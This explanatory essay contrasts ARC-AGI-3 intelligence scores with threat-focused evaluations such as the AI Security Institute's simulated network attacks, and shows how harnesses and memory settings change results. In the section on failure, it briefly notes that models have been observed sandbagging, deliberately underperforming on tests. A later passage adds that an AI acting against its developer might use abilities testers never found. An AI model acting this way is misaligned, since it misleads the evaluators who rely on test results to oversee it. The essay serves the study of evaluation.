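# Why benchmarks built to measure general intelligence mislead risk assessment

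## Two kinds of AI test and the questions they answer

In the same week of spring 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of general intelligence, and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. The score comes from *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, an article by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the intelligence test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the attack test, and Axios reported the result in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Both results are sound, and they are compatible because the two tests measure different things.

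AI developers, governments and independent researchers test models, and much of what the public knows about AI comes from the scores. Some tests are meant to track how close machines have come to human intelligence, and others are meant to warn of harm. These purposes call for opposite choices about how much help to give a model during the test.

A general-intelligence benchmark is meant to measure how well a system reasons or learns on unfamiliar problems by itself, so its rules usually limit outside help. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, consists of small puzzle games that the model has to work out without instructions or tools. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the rules are strict because the score would otherwise partly measure the intelligence of a person who wrote special software to help the model through the games.

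A threat-focused evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a specific harmful task, or help a person carry it out, under realistic conditions. Testers start from a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. AISI's simulated attack is an example, in which a model attempts a multi-step attack in a simulated computer network called a cyber range.

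A school takes away a pupil's calculator to test arithmetic, but a bank assessing whether a thief could work out the combination of its safe should allow for the possibility that the thief has one.

### The parts of a test

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. When someone asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord, the model writes the letter. The chat window and filters are separate software.

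The harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use, what information it keeps between steps and how long it can run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such software scaffolding and gives the example of a calculator app that improves a model's mathematics. Modest changes to a harness can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

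Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word, so "unlockable" might be split into "un", "lock" and "able". Test-time compute is the computing a model may use while working on a task, and testers usually count it in tokens. More of it allows more thinking. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning system, which writes out intermediate steps first, worked through a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before correctly answering the coffee bean. Test rules often cap test-time compute, sometimes by dollar amount. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries that get $50 of computing for 120 tasks.

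Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get the best performance a model is capable of. They rewrite the instructions, add tools or train the model further on the kind of task being tested, much as a teacher might reword a question, hand a student scrap paper and allow a second try.

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A repair that takes a good mechanic an hour counts as a one-hour task even if a machine does it in a minute. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks in that collection and relied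 on expert estimates for the rest, so the human times are approximate too.

All those qualifications belong to the result. Drop the token limit or the success rate and the 16 minutes no longer mean much.

### The rules decide, whoever runs the test

A single organisation can test under very different rules, so tests cannot be sorted into the two kinds by whether ARC Prize or AISI ran them.

AISI imposes the 2.5-million-token limit, along with a simple harness, so that it can compare models across time, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. In its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that scores would still rise beyond that. The capped collection tests skills that attackers use, but like a benchmark it gives every model equal conditions, which hides some of what each can do. The ranges are a better guide to what a well-funded attacker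 could achieve, though they too are likely to underestimate what more computing would bring.

ARC Prize has also tested one model, a successor to GPT-5.5, under two sets of rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, in which it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It scores 99.9% with the looser Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score measures a model with working memory of the sort it would have in a commercial product, rather than one with little more than its own notes. Both scores come from a harmless puzzle game, so neither is a measure of a threat.

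### What success and failure prove

A success is easier to interpret than a failure. When a model completes a task, we know it can do that task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such a result as a lower bound, meaning that the model's true capability is at least that high. A single success doesn't show how reliable the model is. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is too unreliable for ordinary work, but that rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

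A completed test proves an ability only under the conditions of that test. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a person or system can do "in specific conditions". AISI's ranges are small networks with no active defences, and the model starts with access already gained, so completing a range proves an ability only against networks like these, from that starting point. Applying the result to other conditions requires further argument and could overestimate or underestimate the model's ability. Bengio and colleagues find that systems often do worse in practice than in tests. They cite an agent whose code worked but needed a good deal of human repair before a real project could use it. Barnett and Thiergart raise the opposite possibility, that systems could do better in practice because real settings allow approaches the testers never tried.

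Success on a benchmark is also hard to interpret because the model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. In that case, it can solve those problems, but we can't infer that it can reason generally.

Failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens, lacked a tool or received poor instructions. It may also have held back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. The score alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024 in which a low score greatly understated a model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, initially exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With better scaffolding, built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt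 and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

So a low score under restrictions is also a lower bound, and the model's true ability may be higher by an unknown amount. But a developer that justifies releasing a model by claiming it is too weak to help an attacker needs an upper bound, a level the model's ability does not exceed.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the problem into mathematics. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take as the estimate the highest level at which a model passes a test. They also assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can err only downwards. How far it errs depends on how well the tests cover each level. If the coverage is an even rate *k* per unit of the scale, the chance that the estimate falls short of the truth by at least *d* units is

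e^(−*kd*).

With *k* at 0.5, the chance of a shortfall of four units or more is e^(−2), about 14%, and the average shortfall is close to two units. If the evaluators have no working tests for the four units just below the model's true level, coverage there is zero and the chance of a shortfall of at least four units rises to 100%. The formula assumes that tests never raise a false alarm, which is generous, because a cyber range without defenders can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in the field. But it does show that a gap in testing produces a low estimate of danger whether or not the danger is low.

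Researchers disagree about whether any test can supply an upper bound, though by less than their wording suggests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk. To get this bound, the developer hires a team to play the attacker, and the team must be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. For example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. If the contractors cannot get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists are unlikely to manage it either.

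The bound holds only for a fixed situation, so the developer has to repeat the exercise as harnesses and training methods improve, and keep the model on its own secure servers in the meantime. Once anyone can download the model, the team would have to stand in for the whole research community, which Redwood Research thinks is probably impossible.

Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that this logic applies to human misuse. But they judged it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would, in practice, overlook important threats or draw out too little of what models could do, and they note that a hostile state might have more expertise than any team of evaluators. They reject the bound outright for an AI system that acts by itself against its developer's wishes, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester had found. The bound therefore depends on whether testers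 can get more out of a model than anyone else will, including the model itself.

Failure is therefore stronger evidence of inability the harder the testers tried to get the system to succeed. If a skilled team has worked for months with every tool and the system still fails, that is considerable evidence that it can't do the task. A failure on a test that withholds tools by design is very little evidence, and neither side of this dispute offers a way to infer an upper limit on the system's abilities from such a score.

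### From a score to a statement about risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A test score is neither of these. Getting from one to the other takes several steps, each with its own evidence:

1. The score: how many games the model won, or how many attacks it finished.
2. The test conditions: the tools, memory, tokens and attempts the model had, and the defences it faced.
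3. The ability: what the model can do beyond the tasks in the test, judged from the score in the light of those conditions.
4. The ability in an actor's hands: who can get the model, what skill and money they add, and which safeguards they must get past.
5. The likelihood and severity of harm: how often someone would try, how often real defences would fail, and how much damage would follow.

A general-intelligence benchmark measures a broad ability, such as learning the rules of a new game. Its designers chose the tasks for their novelty, without considering whether they resemble anything an attacker does. The benchmark doesn't specify an attacker, the attacker's tools or a route to harm, so a reader who wants to assess risk has to find that information elsewhere.

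Threat-focused evaluators start with the risk instead. In Redwood Research's procedure, they first choose a way to measure it, such as the number of hidden security holes a model would insert into a company's code each month. They then build a substitute task that resembles the dangerous one, get the model to perform as well as it can on that task, and extrapolate from the result to the original measure. The test includes the actor from the start, represented by a red team or a set of realistic advantages.

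The likelihood and severity of harm are usually still missing. AISI acknowledges that its evidence does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. Risk also depends on who has access to the model. Mythos Preview finished the same simulated attack in three of ten runs, and Axios reported that Anthropic had given it to only about 40 organisations. Opening the model to everyone would have increased the risk without changing that score.

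Risk can also grow after testing ends. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists factors outside the AI system among the limits of testing: a model might later use newer models as tools, or society might prove less resilient than the evaluators assumed. The paper calls evaluation necessary but not sufficient for managing extreme risks.

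## What a test of general intelligence withholds, and why

ARC-AGI-3's rules follow from a definition of intelligence that François Chollet published in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), several years before the games were made. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, later co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark. In the paper, he objected to judging machines by their skill at a chosen task. His main example was chess. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that a machine would need the whole range of human reasoning to play it well. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned very little about human thought from building a machine that could play chess.

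A person who plays chess at a high level must have learned it using a general ability that would also serve for other things. A machine can play as well without that ability, because its developers can write their own knowledge into the program or supply so much practice data that it rarely encounters anything new. Chollet describes a simple table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. Given unlimited data for any video game, such a table could master it, but it still could not play a game it had no data for.

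### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the test departs from the practice. Slightly simplified, the formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value someone places on solving it.
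- *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that end in a solution, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.
- *GD* is generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution that the system would still have to work out, given its starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits the practice examples.
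- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system's starting knowledge already supplies.
- *E* is experience, the new and relevant information that the system receives during practice, on the same scale as *P*. Repeating something the system has already absorbed adds nothing.

Points on a line can illustrate generalisation difficulty. Suppose the point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule, "true if above zero", fits both points but fails on −0.1, whose label is "true". A learner that kept the original points and gave each new point the label of the nearest one would get it right.

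Made-up numbers show how the whole formula works. Two systems always solve a puzzle for which *ω* and *θ* are 1 and *GD* is 0.4. Both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its result is 0.4/0.4 = 1. The second needs experience of 0.7, so its result is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The second counts as half as intelligent as the first, even though both end up equally good at the puzzle.

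Chollet concedes that measuring a real system's prior knowledge in full is generally impractical. He advises benchmark designers to control these quantities instead, by listing the knowledge a test assumes, allowing only a human-sized amount of practice, and using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. He presents the formula as a useful definition of intelligence for steering research, not as the one true definition.

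### Danger as reachable skill

Danger has no standard formula to set beside this one. A simple expression, invented here for comparison and not taken from Chollet or any evaluator, is

*D* = the maximum, over every *r* in *R*, of the model's skill when it has *r*

*R* is the set of resources an actor can bring to a harmful task, in any combination: tools, expert advice, stolen passwords, computing power, further training, and repeated attempts. *D* is the greatest skill the actor can reach with them. *D* is still not a measure of risk.

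Chollet's intelligence formula discounts help that an estimate of danger has to count. Suppose an attacker gives a model a library of working exploits, programs that take advantage of known software flaws. In the formula, *P* rises because the model now starts with much of the solution, and *GD* falls because little remains to be worked out, so the model's measured intelligence at the task drops towards zero. But *D* rises, perhaps by a lot. A new resource can never lower *D*, since the attacker can ignore anything that doesn't help.

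Chollet's concept of potential is close to *D*. It is the highest skill a system could reach on a task after the best possible practice. He advises that a benchmark of intelligence should not measure potential alone. He also accepts that skill itself is the right measure when the only aim is to do the task, as it is for a thief who wants one customer database.

### The launch rules of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys or clicks a cell, and sees what changes. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (version of 20 April 2026) sets out the rules and the reasons for them.

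Players aren't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, because the designers want to test whether a system can explore and set itself a goal without instructions. For a similar reason, the games contain no words, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that an object still exists when something covers it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's contest, children typically have this knowledge before the age of four.

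ARC Prize supplies no tools either. Its designers say that people solve the games without outside tools, and they want to test models under the same conditions. A provider could still run its own tools behind its interface, where the testers can't see them. ARC Prize has since published a testing policy that keeps code execution off by default. It singles out web search as a danger to the test, because a model that searched the web could leak the secret games.

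Every model receives the same short prompt, so that the results are comparable. It begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", followed by a request for an action and a notice that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human players worked under the same conditions, with an equivalent prompt and a list of the available actions. Neither they nor the models learned that this was an ARC Prize test.

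The official leaderboard excludes any harness built for these games. The paper states the designers' view that a future general intelligence "will not need task-specific external handholding". People disagreed over where to draw this line during 2026, as providers offered more features for managing a model's memory. Chollet's later version of the rule, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, bars a harness that is custom-made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use.

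ARC Prize published 25 of its games as a demonstration and kept 110 secret, half for testing commercial models and half for its contest. The designers had reason to worry about models trained on their test material. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, its reasoning used the benchmark's own code for matching numbers to colours, though the prompt had not mentioned the code. The designers took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC data. They also showed that a program could score 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, and they exclude scores on those games from the official leaderboard.

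Estimating a secret-set score from a public one would be hard, because the April paper describes the public games as the easier set and ARC Prize's later policy describes them as the harder one.

The last rule ends a model's attempt at a level once it has used five times as many actions as the median human, because running a leading model through the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The designers consider the loss negligible, since a level that takes five times the human actions earns only 4% under their scoring. Little is lost on that level, but a player has to finish one level to reach the next, so a model that runs out of actions on level two is never tested on level three. ARC Prize also limits spending to $10,000 per run and publishes the result of a single run instead of an average.

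An attacker would ignore nearly all of these rules. Someone who wants to break into a company tells the model what to look for, gives it the manuals and the scanning software, and rewrites the prompt until it works. They can also prepare by practising on a copy of the target, which would be cheating in ARC-AGI-3.

### Tighter limits in the contests

ARC Prize also runs contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and these restrict computing much further. Entries to the 2026 contest run without internet access, which ARC Prize says rules out online models such as GPT and Claude. The hardware ranges from ordinary processors to one type of high-end Nvidia card, the RTX 6000. Even on that card, an open model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) runs so slowly that ARC Prize advises entrants to use it only when they need it.

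The entries that won the first milestone prize in summer 2026 used models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. In a 2025 preview contest, ARC Prize allowed online models only if anyone could reproduce the entry within eight hours for less than $1,000. Entries without online models got eight hours on one graphics card.

These limits suit the contest's purpose of producing methods that anyone can use. Winners have to publish their code. The limits also suit Chollet's view of intelligence. The notes to the ARC Prize leaderboard define true intelligence as solving problems efficiently with minimal resources. But a criminal group could rent many such cards for a week, or pay for a stronger model, and a contest score doesn't measure what the group could do with either.

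### How the score works

*ARC-AGI-3* scores efficiency as well as completion. For each level that an AI system finishes, the testers take the number of actions in the human baseline, *h*, and divide it by the number the system used, *a*. They cap this ratio at 1.15 and square it:

level score = [ min(1.15, *h*/*a*) ]²

Later levels count for more because each level is weighted by its number, so in a game of five levels the last is worth 5/15, or a third. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished, and the overall score is the average over all games. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so the system can reason between moves for as long as its budget lasts without lowering its score.

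The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating a game. The weights account for level one being a tutorial, which even random play sometimes solves. The ratio is squared because a plain ratio would give 50% to a system that used twice as many actions as a human, and the designers thought this made clumsy play look too much like human play. Squaring lowers that score to 25%. The paper puts the maximum for one level at 115%, although the formula as printed allows 1.15², or about 132%. This difference affects only systems that outperform the human baseline.

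An agent could finish every level of every game but always use four times as many actions as the baseline. It would score (1/4)², or 6.25%, on each level. Because all the levels would have the same score, the weights would make no difference, and the agent's final score would also be 6.25%.

A second agent that plays the first two levels of each five-level game exactly as efficiently as the baseline, then gets permanently stuck, would score 3/15, or 20%. That is over three times the score of the first agent, even though the first agent finishes every game and the second finishes none. The scoring is defensible as a judgement about learning, since the first agent may have succeeded by trial and error. But if the last level were a company's customer database, an attacker would care only that the first agent reached it.

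Efficiency can matter to danger. The designers note that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards, and on a well-defended network each extra action could set off an alarm. A measure of danger should include that risk where it exists. But the risk would depend on the defences, and there is no reason to expect it to follow the square of a system's efficiency relative to human players.

### The human baseline

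At launch, *h* was the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap from 100% to 115%. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the best possible result, and a baseline set by a near-record run lowered the scores of everyone who chose wrongly. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

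"Median" here means the upper median, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. If four people finish a level in 15, 20, 25 and 40 actions, the baseline is 25, and an agent that needs 100 actions scores 6.25%. Under the launch rule, the baseline would have been 20 and the same agent would have scored 4%. ARC Prize put the change over the whole benchmark at only about half a percentage point.

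ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as 100% for humans and 0.26% for "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, though most people did not finish every game they tried. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played R11L finished it, but only two of fourteen finished BP35.

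The forum user momom2 complains that the scoring guarantees a high human result, because it uses successful players as the standard, and then penalizes anything less than human. The first point is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the second doesn't explain the low AI scores at launch. A system earns at least 4% for any level it finishes within the five-times limit, so a system with a total below 1% has left at least three quarters of the levels, by weight, unfinished. A more lenient formula would have raised those scores, but they would still have been low.

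### The Duke harness and the case for strict rules

The designers' best evidence for excluding special software is their own experiment. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write and run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so it no longer had to keep every grid in view at once. On the three games used to build it, the model with this harness needed about as many actions as people did.

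On a variant of another game, TR87, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's harness. On BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

The designers concluded that the model could read the grids, because the right software harness was enough to make it win. They also concluded that such harnesses are a poor way to measure progress, because what works on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. The second conclusion goes slightly further than the example supports. TR87 was not one of the three practice games, yet the harness worked very well on it, then failed on another new game that most people also fail.

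Uneven transfer is still a good argument for the rule. A harness contains its author's ideas about how to approach a family of games, which in Chollet's terms are priors supplied by someone else. If ARC Prize had published the 97.1% as a measure of Opus 4.6's intelligence, it would have credited the model with the Duke team's work, and readers would have expected a similar result on BP35. Anyone who wants to know how a system performs on something new without help is right to prefer the score without the harness.

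The same two results mean something different for an estimate of danger, because an attacker can try a harness on many targets and keep only the ones where it works. On TR87, the 97.1% is the better estimate of *D*, and the 0% is a bad guide to what the same model could do with some extra code.

The designers give harnesses a separate community leaderboard and regard them as economically valuable, but warn against reading those scores as progress towards general intelligence. They expect the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models. For example, outsiders first got GPT-3 to write out its reasoning, and OpenAI later built that technique into o1. Help that the rules withhold may therefore come with the product a year later, and this kind of change moved ARC-AGI-3 scores a great deal during 2026.

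### Whether intelligence is a suitable target

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that AI evaluation shouldn't aim at intelligence, because psychology, neuroscience and AI research have never agreed on what it is, which makes it an unstable thing to measure. They compare models' results on the first two ARC benchmarks with their results on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, and find that a model that does better on one doesn't necessarily do better on the other. They would instead measure generality, which they define as expected performance across a broad range of tasks, and how success falls off as tasks get harder.

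Averaging a model's scores across many tasks avoids the argument about what intelligence is, but it wouldn't help much in assessing danger, because a model that is mediocre at a thousand harmless tasks and excellent at one harmful task has a mediocre average.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a milder view, accepting that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubting that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a narrower worry, that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for a particular class of puzzle. Benchmark designers could settle this by following Chollet's own guidelines, which call for statistical evidence that success on the test correlates with success on real tasks.

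*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also observes that a system can outdo an educated adult on tasks that depend on knowledge and still score near the bottom on ARC's puzzles. The puzzles' designers offer a partial explanation in *ARC-AGI-3*, which says that reasoning models do best in subjects that their training covers well and where a machine can check exactly whether an answer is right, as in much of programming. The games are designed so that training coverage doesn't help, and the player has to discover what a right answer would be. Hacking probably gives models both advantages, since there is a large public literature on software flaws and an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. A model could therefore be much more useful to a hacker than its score on unfamiliar games would suggest.

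## How memory and tools changed the scores on ARC-AGI-3

When ARC Prize launched its puzzle games in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By November, several scored above 97%. The models had improved a great deal, but in September ARC Prize had also started publishing a second score for some of them, from a setup that lets a model remember more. Two scores from 2026 are therefore comparable only if they come from the same setup.

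| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

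These are ARC Prize's own scores, on games it keeps secret. For March, *ARC-AGI-3* also lists 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok-4.20. Other accounts of the launch differ slightly. The launch announcement gave a single figure of 0.26% for frontier AI, and *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best launch score at 0.51%. The spring score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It lists Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, lower than its predecessor's score.

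Opus 5's July score was a big jump and may be an underestimate. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testers were short of time and ran the model only at its "High" reasoning setting, not at "Max". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises a less flattering possibility. Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The article adds that this doesn't show training on the exact tasks.

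ARC Prize's *Results* gives one November score per model without naming the harness, so readers have to infer it. It lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's year-end results of 4 December, as the news site Paktechstan reported them, put the same model at 81.2% with the Standard harness, so the higher score must come from the adapter. The same reasoning applies to Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.09% is probably an adapter score too.

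Smaller models mostly stayed near the bottom. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### What each setup keeps between moves

A language model retains nothing between requests, so for each move the harness sends it a text containing whatever the harness has kept from the game so far. Some harnesses include the private reasoning behind the model's earlier moves, and others don't.

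The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the visible reply. Suppose a model works out, over several hundred private words, that the left key turns a block and that the block has to line up with a gap. If it replies only "press left", the next request will contain the new grid and the list of past moves but not the discovery, and the model will have to work it out again. It can avoid this by including the discovery in its reply, so a Standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes.

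OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation can hold at most about 42 grids. A person takes about 50 actions to finish level six of the public game VC33. A model that took as many would lose the first grids before it finished.

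The Provider Adapter harness sends the model's private reasoning back with each request, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also condenses long conversations instead of cutting off the start, a feature called compaction.

### OpenAI's objection and ARC Prize's reply

OpenAI published its post on 29 July, three weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. The company found the score puzzling because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Staff who read some of Sol's attempts saw the model dwell on each action and make little progress, and they blamed the harness. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex.

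Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to about a sixth. Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Its overall score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester would get.

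OpenAI ran this experiment on the 25 public games, whereas Opus 5 earned its 30.2% on the secret games. The Decoder compared that score with OpenAI's 38.3% and reported in its headline that OpenAI's model beat Anthropic's. With the official harness, Sol's score on the secret games was only about 58% of its score on the public ones. If that ratio held with the new settings, 38.3% would correspond to roughly 22% on the secret games, which is below Opus 5's score. The ratio may well not hold, but the difference between the two sets of games made the headline comparison unsafe.

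ARC Prize first answered that its official scores use one standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the main dispute was over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. Chollet's revised rule then allowed such general settings. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

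Both sides had a reasonable idea of fairness. Using identical software gives every model the same test conditions, but it penalises a model trained to rely on reasoning that the software discards. Letting each provider use its own memory features removes that penalty, but a higher score may then partly reflect a better way of condensing conversations. In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score. In its testing policy, it treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and promises to label every result.

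### Astra at six levels of reasoning

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (thousands) | Adapter cost (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
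| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |

With the adapter, the setting hardly affected Astra's score. Even at "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best Standard score. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. On the cases Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

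Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. This could be because a model with its private reasoning switched off writes its reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, the model reasons in private, and the harness discards that reasoning. Chance could also have contributed, since ARC Prize normally publishes single runs.

The result at the "none" setting also complicates OpenAI's account of why memory helps. The model does no private reasoning at that setting, so there is none to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 61 points. Most of that gain presumably came from compaction, which keeps the model from losing its early moves altogether. ARC Prize turned on preserved reasoning and compaction together, so we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed at the higher settings.

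In its Standard runs, Astra had only its notes to rely on, and it invented a shorthand for them. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes like this, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Better notes may partly explain why Astra did so much better than Sol under the same restriction.

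ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works, though before the launch it had expected them to need many more actions even in games they solved. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This pattern helps explain why memory affects the scores so much. If a model either understands a game or doesn't, remembering one discovery can raise its score from almost zero to nearly full marks.

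### The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%

After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The article, published in The Next Web on 6 September, corrected the site's own launch coverage, which had made the same comparison.

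When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still an eightfold increase in two months, so the mistake exaggerated an improvement that was real and large. The closest figure to an adapter score for Sol is OpenAI's 38.3%, which comes from the public games.

Constantin's headline makes the opposite mistake. If the harness alone had produced the 99.9%, similar memory settings should have brought Sol close to that score. Sol instead fell more than 60 points short, on games that were easier for it. Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but it also had to play much better than Sol.

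Reporters could have avoided the confusion, because ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day. A day later, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gave each score with its harness in the opening paragraph.

### Harnesses from outside the labs

The adapter only helps a model keep track of its own work. Other developers went further and built harnesses that include instructions for investigating a game.

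Zeng and colleagues released a system called Schema in July. It has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%. These totals are slightly inflated because when a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

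Sol's results are the cleanest comparison of the year because the model and the games stayed the same. Within a month, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 95.35% with Schema. Anyone who took 13.3% as Sol's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of seven before the end of July.

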